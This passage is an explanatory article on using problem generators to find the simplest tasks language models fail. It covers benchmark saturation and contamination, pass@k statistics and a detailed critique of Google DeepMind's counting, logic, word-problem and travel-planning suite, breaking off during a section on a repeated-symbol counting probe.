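# Finding the simplest problems that large language models fail, with problem generators

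## How a problem generator works and how failure is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, and it answers a question by producing a likely continuation, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers mostly compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers.

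A problem generator replaces a list of test problems with a program that produces any number of new problems of one kind and computes the right answer to each. Its settings can make the problems longer or more involved without changing the rule for solving them, so a researcher can start with problems a child could do and make them harder until a model fails. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging language models by the simplest problem they struggle with as well as by the most difficult one they can solve.

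### Why fixed benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score about the same, close to the highest score achieved so far, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 benchmarks by comparing the spread among the top five scores with the error expected from a test of that size. By their index, 29 were highly or very highly saturated. Larger tests tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks did so. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can also be a good sign, since the models may have mastered the task.

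Contamination does more harm because it changes what a score measures. When test problems, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, the model can recall answers it would otherwise have had to work out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions, later training sets contain similar questions, and some developers add the test questions on purpose. Paraphrased questions also cause contamination, and a filter that matches strings of words can miss them.

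*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four public base models for leaked test questions. Base models have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and then had to keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, along with the official answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in this way. The model scores 91.21 on GSM8K, but only 17.21 if every leaked problem counts as wrong. The lower score is a minimum, since the model might well have solved some of those problems unaided. DeepSeek's comparable model leaked 0.8% of the same test, so leakage varies enormously between developers, and an ordinary table of scores doesn't show how much of a test a model has leaked.

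### The parts of a generator

All problem generators have the same four parts. The size settings are numbers the researcher chooses, such as paragraph length or formula depth. A sampler draws everything else at random, including names, quantities and the order of events. A text template turns the draw into English, and a solver computes the answer. Each generated problem is called an instance. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) describes a generator as a function G(θ, r) = p, where θ is the settings, r is a random seed and p is the problem. Another laboratory with the code and the seed can rebuild the same test, or use a new seed to create a different one.

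The parts need not run in that order. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) generates arithmetic word problems backwards, from the answer. The sampler first picks the form of the conclusion, such as "Sam has some number of apples". It then picks a rule of inference that would yield this conclusion, then the facts that the rule needs, then rules that would yield those facts, and so on until the tree is as deep as the settings require. The facts at the tips of the tree become the sentences of the problem ("Lucy has 10 more apples than Isabella"), and the conclusion at the root becomes the question. The solver has almost nothing left to do because the tree is already the proof. Two of the size settings are depth (the number of steps between the answer and the most distant fact) and width (the number of facts).

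Other generators rely more heavily on the solver. Some problems have several right answers, and a program that stores only one will mark the others wrong. Srivastava and colleagues therefore use software that lists every valid answer, and they accept any of them. They also estimate how much text a solution needs, and shrink the problem by a fifth at a time until the solution should fit within 85% of the model's output limit. Without such a check, accuracy can collapse on large problems because the model runs out of room to write.

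"Count these k words in a paragraph of m words" takes only a few lines of code. This version follows the word-counting task of Malek and colleagues:

1. Choose k and m.
2. Draw a paragraph of roughly m words from a store of text. Malek and colleagues use WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and accept paragraphs of 50 to 150 words at one setting and 150 to 400 at another.
3. Count every word in the paragraph and keep the k most frequent.
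4. Paste those words and the paragraph into a fixed request to count how often each word appears.
5. Store the k counts as the answer, and mark a reply right only if all of them match.

With k = 1 and m = 13, the generator might ask for the number of times "the" appears in this line:

> the boat left the harbour at dawn and the wind followed the boat

The answer is 4. With k = 4 and m = 74, it might ask for "the", "and", "of" and "in" here:

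The river rises in the hills north of the town and runs south to the sea. In spring the water is high and the valley's mills run day and night. In summer the water falls, and the mill owners send men to the hills to clear the springs and channels. The town takes a share of the water and pays the mill owners a fee for it.

The answer is 17, 6, 5 and 4. Anyone who can do the small instance can do the large one with a pencil and some patience. Checking each word of the text against each word on the list takes 13 comparisons in the small instance and 296 in the large one, but each comparison is no harder. The large instance is tedious, meaning that it needs many easy steps, whereas a difficult problem needs an idea or a search.

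Even in a generator this simple, changing one setting can lower accuracy for more than one reason. Raising m lengthens the text and also makes the answers larger, because common words keep recurring. Raising k adds rarer words, which have smaller counts, but each added word gives the solver another running total to keep.

A generator produces new problems for each test, so there is no fixed list that could leak into training data. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that each of their tasks has more than 10^15 possible instances. They calculate that even a training set of a trillion problems would have less than a one in a thousand chance of containing an exact copy of a test problem. This calculation covers only exact copies, and a developer can still train a model on the same generator's output, which they regard as legitimate learning. The smallest problems are also the least protected,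 because they have so few possible instances. For example, there are only 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones, and a training set could easily contain them all.

Researchers have used problem generators since at least 2022, when Veličković and colleagues published the CLRS benchmark. It came with a program that ran classical algorithms from a standard textbook and recorded their steps, so that neural networks could learn to imitate them. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converted thirty of those algorithms into text for language models. It argued that researchers kept building their own synthetic tests and could not compare results. DyVal, which generates mathematics and logic problems, and NPHardEval, which sorts its tasks by computational complexity, also date from 2024. MathGAP then let researchers control the shape of a proof as well as its length. Malek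 and colleagues added nine kinds of statement to MathGAP and used it alongside tasks in counting, logic and travel planning. BeyondBench is a larger framework of the same kind, with 44 tasks, from sorting lists to Sudoku, and results for 101 models.

### Reading a failure curve

A failure curve plots a model's accuracy against a size setting. Opedal and colleagues used 400 problems at each setting. On problems whose proofs branch, the accuracy of all five models in their main experiment fell toward zero as the depth rose from 3 to 6, much faster for some models than for others.

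On some tasks, a model can score above zero by guessing. A model that guesses among four options will be right 25% of the time, so a curve that levels off near 25% shows performance no better than guessing. In one of Malek and colleagues' logic tasks, a model must pick which of four assignments of true and false makes a formula true. At the greatest depth, the seven models in the main results scored between 17% and 43%. A score of 30% on this task is hardly evidence of logic, whereas 30% on the word-counting task would mean that the model had counted correctly for some paragraphs.

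Measured accuracy also varies by chance. If a model would get half of all possible instances right at some size, a sample of 20 could easily contain 8 successes, or 12. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), measures this variation, where p is the accuracy and N the number of instances. For p = 0.5 and N = 20 it is 0.112, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 22 percentage points either way. With 400 instances the margin is about 5 points. Malek and colleagues used 20 instances per setting for most of their tasks, so a drop of ten points between neighbouring settings in their results may be due to chance, but a drop from 100% to 35% is much harder to explain that way.

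The formula is unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. When a model gets 20 out of 20, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the margin, and an appendix by Malek and colleagues reports such results as 1.0 ± 0.00. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, margins that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works at the extremes, or a Bayesian equivalent. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. A model with a perfect score on 20 instances could therefore still be failing nearly one in six, and a search for the smallest problem it fails could miss that problem.

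The size at which a model fails also depends on the accuracy threshold. Suppose a model counts words with 95% accuracy in paragraphs of 100 words, 80% at 200, 50% at 400 and 20% at 800. Of these lengths, the longest it can handle is 100 words if the threshold is 90%, but 400 if the threshold is 50%. A 50% threshold is more lenient for four-option questions, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy and the halfway point between guessing and a perfect score is 62.5%. Comparisons between models mean little unless the threshold and the accuracy expected from guessing are the same.

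### Several attempts at one problem

Most language models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model can get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Researchers therefore often run k attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. All-of-k, usually written pass^k in the literature, is the share for which every attempt is right.

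Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on any attempt at any problem. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right, is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. Its all-of-5, the chance that all five are right, is 0.4^5, or about 1%. The same model at the same size setting can therefore score close to 100% or close to 0%, depending on the measure.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the standard way of estimating pass@k to Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Run n attempts, count the c that succeed, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

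pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Malek and colleagues make exactly five attempts per instance for their pass@5 scores, so the formula gives 1 if any attempt is right and 0 otherwise. With 20 instances, the margin of error is therefore still that of 20 draws, even though the model has written 100 answers. Pass@5 also raises the score that pure guessing can achieve. Guessing among four options succeeds at least once in five tries 76% of the time, so pass@5 would be close to meaningless on the four-option logic tasks, where Malek and colleagues report plain accuracy instead.

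All-of-k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of AI agents by Yao and colleagues, according to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). For a single problem, it is the chance of success raised to the power k. For a set of problems, it is the average of those values, just as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) averages pass@k over problems. This average can differ greatly from the overall success rate raised to the power k. A model that always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 40% on a single try, on pass@5 and on all-of-5. Real results fall between this extreme and the simple power of the overall rate. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models eight times each on auditing tasks. The best model passed 69% of the tasks on a single attempt and 44% on all eight, while raising 0.69 to the eighth power would have predicted 5%. Instances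 from one generator at one setting are more alike than audit tasks, so the simple power should be a closer approximation for them.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and all-of-k where users need the same good result every time. For failure curves, pass@k shows whether the model can produce the answer at all, while all-of-k shows how far someone can rely on the model without checking. The all-of-k curve drops at smaller problem sizes. A wide gap between the two means that the model can find solutions but doesn't find them consistently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about the gap between pass@k and single attempts.

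Zero successes do not prove that a model's chance of success is zero, and the test may be at fault. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on all of a hundred attempts, the task is most often broken. When the success rate falls to zero, researchers should therefore check the generator before attributing the failures to the model.

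## Google DeepMind's suite of counting, logic, word-problem and travel tasks

Malek and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted problems that people would find easy, if tedious, but that every language model of the time would fail at high enough settings. They built generators for counting, logic formulas, arithmetic word problems and travel planning. (The rest of their paper covers unpuzzles, which are famous puzzles edited slightly so that the answer becomes obvious.) They say that larger instances "do not become more difficult, just more tedious", though this is truer of some tasks than others.

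The main results cover seven models. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are reasoning models. The other four are OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, a smaller Google model that anyone can download. An appendix adds OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, the newest model tested on the generated tasks. The oldest is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

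The counting, word-problem and travel tasks are scored by pass@5, at least in the main results, and the logic tasks are scored by plain accuracy. The margins of error in the appendix imply that one logic task used 60 formulas per setting and the other used 40, instead of the usual 20 instances.

### Counting words and letters

The paragraphs in the word-counting task are all lower case with a space around every word, so the model always receives a given word as the same tokens.

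When asked to count one word in a short paragraph, all seven models scored 95% or 100%. With six words to count in a paragraph of 150 to 400 words, o1 still scored 95%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40%, R1 35%, GPT-4o 30%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 25% and Gemma 3 5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored zero, never getting all six counts right in a hundred attempts, five at each paragraph. With three words, it scored 5% while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 65%, so training a model to reason at length did not reliably help it count.

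The scoring rule accounts for some of the drop from one word to six. A model that counts any single word correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get all six right only 26% of the time (0.8^6), even if keeping six counts at once is no harder for it than keeping one. Scoring each word separately would show how much harder the counting itself became.

o1's accuracy fell below 40% only on much longer texts, of about 2,000 words or more, with three or more words to count. Malek and colleagues report this in one sentence, without the full failure curve, and they call the figure "accuracy", so it may not be pass@5. It is still one of the plainest failures in the suite, because a person can count occurrences of three words in a few pages of text by making tally marks.

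The letter-counting generator follows these steps:

1. Draw a paragraph within the length limits.
2. Count every character in it.
3. Pick one of the ten most frequent characters at random.
4. Ask how many times it appears.

For example, the letter t appears five times in "the boat left the harbour at dawn". On real paragraphs, o1 scored 100% at both lengths. The next best of the seven models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30% on the shorter paragraphs and 25% on the longer ones. R1 scored 5% and 0%.

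Malek and colleagues blame tokenization for letters being harder to count than words. A model receives "harbour" as one or two tokens and doesn't get its seven letters separately unless it spells the word out. This explanation is reasonable, but letters are harder partly because the answers are bigger. In a paragraph of a hundred words, the most common word might occur six or seven times, while a common letter occurs perhaps 20 to 60 times. Testing models on a rare letter, or on a word that occurs 40 times, would separate the two effects.

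The newer o3 did worse than o1 at this task, scoring 80% on the shorter paragraphs and 45% on the longer ones. Nine right out of 20, against o1's 20 out of 20, is too wide a gap to be chance. Yet o3 scored at least 95% at every word-counting setting, so it could evidently keep count. Malek and colleagues mention that o3 often returned only a final answer to unpuzzles. It may have put less effort into spelling out the letters, but their experiments don't test this.

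### Evaluating logic formulas

A propositional formula consists of symbols that are either true or false, joined by operators such as "and", "or", "not" and "implies". It can be drawn as a tree, with the operators at the branching points and the symbols at the tips. Its depth is the number of levels below the top of the tree. In the evaluation task, only one of four assignments of true and false to the symbols makes the formula true.

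The generator works as follows:

1. Start at the top of the tree. Place an operator with probability 80%, and otherwise a symbol.
2. If it is an operator, make it "not" with probability 15%. Otherwise choose an operator that joins two branches: "and", "or" and "implies" each have a 30% chance, and "is equivalent to" has 10%.
3. Do the same for each branch, always placing a symbol on reaching the maximum depth.
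4. Draw names for the symbols from a vocabulary.
5. Draw random assignments until one makes the formula true and three make it false, then shuffle them.

A small instance might be:

> (P or not Q) and (R implies P)
>
> A: P false, Q true, R false
> B: P true, Q true, R false
> C: P false, Q false, R true
> D: P false, Q true, R true

Only B makes both brackets true. In A and D, the first bracket is false because P and "not Q" are both false. In C, the first bracket is true, but the second is false because R is true and P is false.

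With 16 different symbols, o1 scored 100% at depth 4, 73% at depth 8 and 35% at depth 12. Guessing would score 25%, and the depth 12 score has a margin of error of 12 points either way, so o1 could have been guessing at that depth. The newer o3 scored 93% at depth 8 and 45% at depth 12. Using 8 symbols instead of 16 made little difference to either model.

These three depths are not evenly spaced in size. A formula of depth d can have up to 2^d symbols at its tips, which gives 16, 256 and 4,096 for the three depths. Few formulas come anywhere near the limit, because many branches stop early. At any point above the maximum depth, the rules above give two branches with probability 0.68, one branch with probability 0.12, and a symbol with probability 0.20. The average number of symbols L at depth d is therefore

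L(d) = 0.2 + 1.48 × L(d − 1), with L(0) = 1.

Under the published rules, the average formula would have about 6 symbols at depth 4, 32 at depth 8 and 156 at depth 12, growing about fivefold with each step. The rules would also make a fifth of all formulas a single symbol, which any of these models could evaluate. GPT-4o scored only 17% at depth 12, less than it would get from those formulas alone, so the program probably discards them, and the true averages are probably somewhat higher.

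Malek and colleagues call their problems "quite easy for humans". That is clearly true at depth 4, but an average formula at depth 12 needs about 180 separate operations for each assignment tried, and the solver may have to try several. Each step is easy, but one misread bracket can make the answer wrong, and many people would probably make a mistake somewhere. They report no human scores for any of the generated tasks, since their human participants graded answers to unpuzzles. So nobody knows how much of the drop between depth 8 and depth 12 a careful person would also show, or how long that person would need.

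Shortcuts make some long formulas much easier than their length suggests. One example in the appendix has roughly this shape:

> thrilling and ((not thrilling or [a very long part]) or (dark or thrilling))

If "thrilling" is false, the formula is false. If it is true, the last bracket is true and so is everything else. The long part therefore makes no difference, and the answer must be D, the only option in which "thrilling" is true. o1 identified the bracket containing "dark or thrilling" but treated it as standing outside the first "and", so it found both C and D correct and answered C. The printed formula leaves out the long part and has one closing bracket too many, so readers can't tell how clear the original was. Still, the question allowed only one right option, and o1 did not treat finding two as a sign of a misreading.

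### Negating logic formulas

In the negation task, a model sees a statement and must pick its exact opposite from four options. The statements can also include "for all" and "there exists". Whenever the generator chooses an operator, it picks one of these two with probability 20%, "not" with probability 20%, and an operator joining two branches with probability 60%. It then works out the correct negation by the standard rules and makes each wrong option by changing the correct one in two random places. A change might swap one symbol for another, replace "and" with "or", turn "for all" into "there exists", or delete a "not".

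Take the statement "for all x in D, P(x) or Q". To negate it, turn "for all" into "there exists", "or" into "and", and put "not" in front of each part. The options might be:

> A: there exists x in D such that not P(x) or Q
> B: there exists x in D such that not P(x) and not Q
> C: for all x in D, not P(x) and not R
> D: there exists x in D such that P(x) implies not Q

B is right, but a model could also find it without reading the statement, by choosing the option with the most common version of each part. Three of the four options begin with "there exists", and three have "not P(x)". "And" is the only joining word that occurs twice. Two options have "not Q", while the others have "Q" and "not R". B has all of these common parts because the three wrong options are altered copies of it. This trick works even better on long formulas, where two wrong options are seldom altered in the same place.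 A high score on this task therefore doesn't prove that a model can negate a formula. There is no sign that any model used the trick deliberately, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in one published response, called the formula extremely complex and chose an option by its overall structure.

The generator also checks only that the four options are worded differently. If a "wrong" option differs from the right one only inside a part that doesn't affect whether the formula is true, like the very long part in the "thrilling" example, the two options mean the same thing. This probably matters little in practice, because a solver that follows the standard rules will still arrive at the stored answer.

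Most models did better on negation than on evaluation at the same depth. At depth 12, with single letters as symbols, o1 scored 75%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80% and o3 88%. However, negation formulas branch less often, so they are much shorter at a given depth. The same kind of calculation gives an average of about 32 symbols at depth 12, the same as for evaluation at depth 8. On evaluation at depth 8 with 16 symbols, o1 scored 73%, close to its 75% on negation at depth 12.

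Malek and colleagues also varied the vocabulary, using single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 letters. At depth 12, o1's score fell from 75% with letters to 62% with random strings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 80% to 62%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both at that depth, and it scored higher with random strings than with letters at depths 4 and 8. The Gemini results contradict the paper's statement that scores were universally best with letters and worst with random strings.

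Four of R1's scores on this task look wrong. It scored 15% with every vocabulary at depth 4 and 17% with letters at depth 8, but 88% and 90% with the other vocabularies at depth 8 and 82% with letters at depth 12. The low scores are the first four rows of the results, and a real weakness with small formulas would be unlikely to end partway through depth 8. R1 also did worse than guessing in these four settings, which had 40 formulas each. It got about 25 of the 160 right, while guessing would have given about 40. Most likely, the program failed to read many of R1's answers in the early runs and marked them wrong. Whatever the cause, these four scores should not count as evidence about R1's logic.

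### Word problems built from proof trees

For word problems, Malek and colleagues extended the proof-tree generator of Opedal and colleagues. They weighted each rule of inference to control how often the program chooses it, and capped the number of facts at 20. They also added nine kinds of statement, which let the people in the problems eat their apples, swap them, pool them and share them equally, or hand them all over if they have more than a certain number.

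A small instance with some of the added statements could read:

> Bea has 6 plums. The number of plums that Bea has increases by 2 times. Tom has 4 plums. Bea and Tom redistribute their plums so that each has the same number. Ana has 3 plums. If Tom has more than 5 plums, Tom gives them all to Ana. How many plums does Ana have?

Bea's plums double to 12. Adding Tom's 4 makes 16, so each of them ends up with 8. Tom now has more than 5, so all 8 go to Ana, who finishes with 11. The phrase "increases by 2 times" follows the generator's wording and means "is multiplied by 2", although some readers would take it to mean that Bea gained 12 and now has 18.

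With only the original statements, o1 solved 100%, 60% and 35% of the problems at maximum depths of 3, 6 and 9, and R1 solved 100%, 95% and 55%. Adding the new statements had mixed effects. o1's score rose to 70% at depth 6 and 55% at depth 9, while R1's fell to 65% at depth 6. With only 20 problems, o1's improvements could easily be due to chance.

Another reason is how the program weights the statements. One of the original statements is especially awkward because it compares two gaps. Its weight is 10 out of 17 in the original set, so the program chooses it for more than half the steps where every rule is available, but its weight is only 10 out of 76 in the larger set. Switching on the new statements therefore adds variety but also removes most of the awkward comparisons, so comparing the two sets of scores does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar statements.

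The awkward statement works like this:

> Ruth has 20 plums. Noah has 6 more plums than Jean. The number of plums that Jean has more than Noah is equal to the difference between the number of plums Carl and Ruth have. How many plums does Carl have?

The program always subtracts in the order in which it names the people. Jean has fewer plums than Noah, so the number that Jean "has more than Noah" is −6. Carl's number minus Ruth's is also −6, so Carl has 14. In ordinary English a difference is positive, so a reader could fairly argue that 26 fits just as well. The appendix prints a 13-sentence problem with five such comparisons, four of them negative. The models' published answers mostly follow the program's convention, but in one case o1 found that Gregorio had either 15 onions or 1 and could not determine which. The problem also included his age, 35, which was irrelevant. Because 15 plus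 a later gift of 20 would make 35, o1 called the age "very likely a hint" and answered 35.

Other errors are unrelated to wording. In one problem with the added statements, Thaddeus starts with 2 blueberries, a number that has to be worked out from a comparison with Gregory, who has 3. Milo then splits 76 blueberries equally between Thaddeus and Della, which should leave Thaddeus with 40. o1 left out the first 2 and continued with 38. Its later steps were all correct, but its final answer was 23 instead of 25.

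o1's failure on so many problems of this size is harder to explain. The branching problems of Opedal and colleagues grow much faster with depth. By their formula, a problem has 10 facts at depth 3, 84 or 85 at depth 6, and 170 at depth 7. On 400 problems of depth 7, o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, solved 76.5% with a limit of 10,000 tokens, but only 0.25% with a limit of 4,096, because it ran out of tokens. The later o1, with up to five attempts at each problem, scored only 35% on problems with at most 20 facts.

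The number of facts can't account for this. One difference is that nobody gives anything away in the branching problems, so each person has the same number of apples throughout. In Malek and colleagues' problems, gifts change the numbers, and a solver has to work out whether a comparison refers to the time before or after a gift. This may make the problems harder, or it may make some of them ambiguous. Having people check the stored answers would show which.

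### Adding people and sentences that don't matter

Another version of the word-problem generator hides the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. It starts from a proof tree with a maximum depth of 5 and at most 20 facts. It then copies the tree, changes all the names in the copy and mixes the copied facts with the original ones. It can also insert filler sentences about people's ages, marriages and personalities. The settings are S, the number of filler sentences, and P, which is the number of irrelevant people according to the main text. But P seems to count copies of the tree, since a single copy printed in the appendix introduces 17 names.

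At P = 1 with no filler, R1 scored 75%, and o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored 50%. Adding 60 filler sentences lowered R1's score to 50% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 20%, but o1's only to 45%. At P = 6 with 60 filler sentences, R1 scored 35%, o1 30% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0%.

The copies keep all the numbers of the original and change only the names. If the question asks about Lindsay, who has 13 apples, the person in Lindsay's place in each copy also has 13. A solver that followed the wrong copy throughout would still give the right answer. The copies make the text longer and the relevant facts harder to find, but a correct answer doesn't show that the solver used the right person's facts. Using different numbers in each copy would make the test stricter.

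Shuffling the sentences may cause a more serious problem. Malek and colleagues describe shuffling the facts before inserting the filler. Opedal and colleagues warn that gifts are the only statements in their set whose order matters, since having 5 apples before a gift is different from having 5 apples after it. When they shuffled sentences, they used only problems without gifts. If the newer generator moves a gift past the sentence that gives its owner's number of apples, the story changes and the stored answer may no longer be right. The stories printed in the appendix make sense in the order given, so perhaps the program mixes the copies together but keeps the order within each one. If it doesn't, the generator caused some of the errors in these results.

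Shuffling also makes fair problems much harder. o1-preview solved 5% and R1 solved 11% of 100 of the depth-7 problems with their sentences in random order, though Opedal and colleagues allowed them 25,000 tokens each. These problems contained no gifts or irrelevant people.

### Planning a trip

In the travel task a model receives a list of cities, the connections between them and the price of each connection by bus, train, ferry and so on. It must plan a trip from one given city to another that passes through at least N different cities and stays within a budget. The generator builds the problem in this way:

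1. Pick S cities at random from the hundred largest in the United States, and A kinds of transport.
2. For each ordered pair of cities, include a connection with probability 50%.
3. Give each connection between 1 and A kinds of transport, each with a random price between $10 and $100.
4. Start in a random city and keep taking the cheapest connection to a city not yet visited, until the route has N cities. If the route reaches a dead end, start again somewhere else.
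5. Make the first city the start, the last city the destination and the total price the budget.

With four cities, an instance might look like this:

> Boise to Fresno: bus $12, train $30
> Boise to Mesa: bus $25
> Fresno to Mesa: train $15
> Fresno to Tulsa: bus $40
> Mesa to Fresno: bus $18
> Mesa to Tulsa: bus $20, car $52
>
> Start in Boise and end in Tulsa. Visit at least 4 cities. Spend no more than $47.

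Only two routes visit each city once. Visiting Fresno and then Mesa costs $12 + $15 + $20 = $47, exactly the budget. Visiting Mesa first costs $83.

Of all the generated tasks, this one fits the description "easy but tedious" least well, because the solver has to search through routes and the number of routes grows very quickly. With 10 cities and 5 to visit, there are 336 possible orders for the stops between start and destination, and about 21 of them have all the connections they need. With 20 cities and 8 to visit, there are more than 13 million, of which about 104,000 have the connections. A solver can abandon a route as soon as it exceeds the budget, but a person with a pencil would still face a long search with no obvious place to begin.

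Step 4, however, creates a shortcut. A solver that always takes the cheapest connection to a new city will retrace the generator's route and arrive at the right destination with the budget exactly spent (unless two prices are equal). In the small example, this means $12 to Fresno, $15 to Mesa and $20 to Tulsa. A solver that tries this rule first needs only seven easy choices for the largest instances. The rule is a natural one to try, although nothing in the problem indicates that it will work. The task may therefore measure whether a model tries the rule and follows it carefully more than it measures planning. The generator could remove the shortcut by setting the budget from a different route.

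In the main results, which use four kinds of transport, o1 scored 100% at every setting except the largest, where it scored 75%. When the task grew from 10 cities with 5 to visit to 20 cities with 8 to visit, R1's score fell from 90% to 5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 70% to 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored zero at every setting. It tended to write out a plan without any working, and the plans went over budget or visited too few cities.

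Other models tried a few routes and then declared the problem impossible, although the generator guarantees a solution. GPT-4o, for example, had to visit five cities on a budget of $68. It gave up after two routes, one costing $129 and the other costing $69 and visiting only four cities. Models also made arithmetic mistakes. One of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plans had legs costing $16, $32, $22 and $43, and it gave the total as $93, within the budget of $100. The appendix corrects this to $103, but the true sum is $113. People also make mistakes in simple, tedious work, and without human scores it is unclear how often they would make them on these tasks.

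### Where the published scores disagree

According to the appendix, its results are those of the main text with margins of error and o3 added. The table shows the appendix's scores for four of the models at the smallest and largest settings.

| Task | Smallest and largest settings | o1 | o3 | R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words | 1 word in 50 or more; 6 words in 150 or more | 100%, 95% | 95%, 100% | 95%, 35% | 100%, 40% |
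| Counting a letter | 50 or more words; 150 or more | 100%, 100% | 80%, 45% | 5%, 0% | 30%, 25% |
| Evaluating formulas, 16 symbols | depth 4; depth 12 | 100%, 35% | 100%, 45% | 100%, 35% | 98%, 35% |
| Negating formulas, letters | depth 4; depth 12 | 95%, 75% | 100%, 88% | 15%, 82% | 95%, 80% |
| Word problems, original statements | depth 3; depth 9 | 100%, 35% | 70%, 75% | 100%, 55% | 90%, 20% |
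| Word problems, irrelevant facts | P = 1, S = 0; P = 6, S = 60 | 50%, 30% | 60%, 30% | 75%, 35% | 50%, 0% |
| Travel planning | 10 cities, visit 5; 20 cities, visit 8 | 95%, 50% | 55%, 75% | 90%, 5% | 45%, 5% |

The appendix and the main text give the same scores for counting and evaluating formulas, but different scores for travel planning. With 10 cities and 8 to visit, o1 scored 100% in the main text and 65% in the appendix, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35% and 15%. The main text labels its travel scores pass@5, which means a problem counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The appendix scores may be lower because they come from a single attempt at each problem. They are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with single attempts at 20 problems.

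R1's travel scores are the same in both sets of results, though, at 90%, 45% and 5% for the comparable settings. Five attempts would normally raise a score of 45% at least a little, so perhaps R1 had only one attempt in both. The main text would then be comparing one attempt by R1 with five by o1, and the gap between the two models would be narrower than it looks. It would still be wide at the largest setting, with 50% for o1 and 5% for R1.

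GPT-4o's scores show a different mismatch. On word problems with one copied tree and no filler, it scored 58% in the main text and 30% in the appendix. With six copies and no filler, it scored lower in the main text (0%) than in the appendix (10%), so extra attempts can't be the whole explanation. A score of 58% is also impossible on 20 problems if each is marked right or wrong, since every score would be a multiple of 5%. All of GPT-4o's main-text scores on this task and on travel are multiples of 2%, which suggests a separate run with 50 problems. The appendix also labels two columns Gemini 2.5, although their scores nearly all match those of the Gemini 2.0 models in the main text. It describes the travel experiments as varying the kinds of transport and always visiting 5 cities, while the main text always has 4 kinds of transport and varies the number of visits.

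o3's results don't fit a simple story of decline with size either. It scored lower than o1 on the smallest word problems and travel problems, yet did no worse on the largest ones than on the smallest. With 20 instances per setting, its apparent improvement from 55% to 75% on travel could be chance. But a model that fails 30% of depth-3 word problems and 25% of depth-9 ones is probably not failing because the problems are too long. Its mistakes on small instances may come from ambiguous wording, from answers the program could not read or from too little effort, and a look at the individual answers would help to tell these apart.

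The most dependable evidence that models fail as problems grow is therefore o1's accuracy at evaluating formulas, which fell from 100% to near the level of guessing. The main text and the appendix agree on this result, each setting was tested with 60 formulas, and the other models' accuracy fell too. The size at which accuracy drops still depends on the model. At depth 8, o1 solved 73% of the formulas, while o3, released about four months after the tested version of o1, solved 93%.

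Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the suite on models from 2026, so the problem sizes at which current models fail these tasks are unknown. The generators can easily produce larger problems. Raising the depth of the evaluation task from 12 to 16 would lengthen the average formula from about 156 symbols to about 750, and at that length the claim that the task is easy for people would need human scores to support it.

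## Counting one repeated symbol until the count fails

A model that counts a word in a paragraph, as in Google DeepMind's suite, must first tell that word apart from the others. Dai and Fan removed this step in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026). Their generator repeats one symbol ("a, a, a, a"), and the model must say how many there are. The only size setting is the length of the list. They use the generator to measure a model's counting capacity, the longest list that the model counts reliably.

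Dai and Fan, both at Stanford University, published that paper in May 2026 with results for 126 models and model variants. They have since revised it twice, first as *Language models fail at extended rule following* (2026) and then as *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. The current version covers 205 models, scores them more strictly and makes narrower claims.

### Why the list contains a single symbol

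Counting identical letters in a list such as "a, a, a" requires no recall of facts or interpretation of sentences. It also avoids most effects of tokenization, which splits text into tokens (words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each one with a number before a model receives it. Because one token can contain several letters, tokenization probably made letters harder to count than words in Google DeepMind's suite. In this list, the commas keep the letters separate. The correct answer is the number of letters, however many tokens the list takes up.

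The test carries some contamination risk, although the first version describes it as having none. Each combination of symbol, separator and length gives only one list, so a developer could easily train a model on all the lists of up to 1,000 letters.

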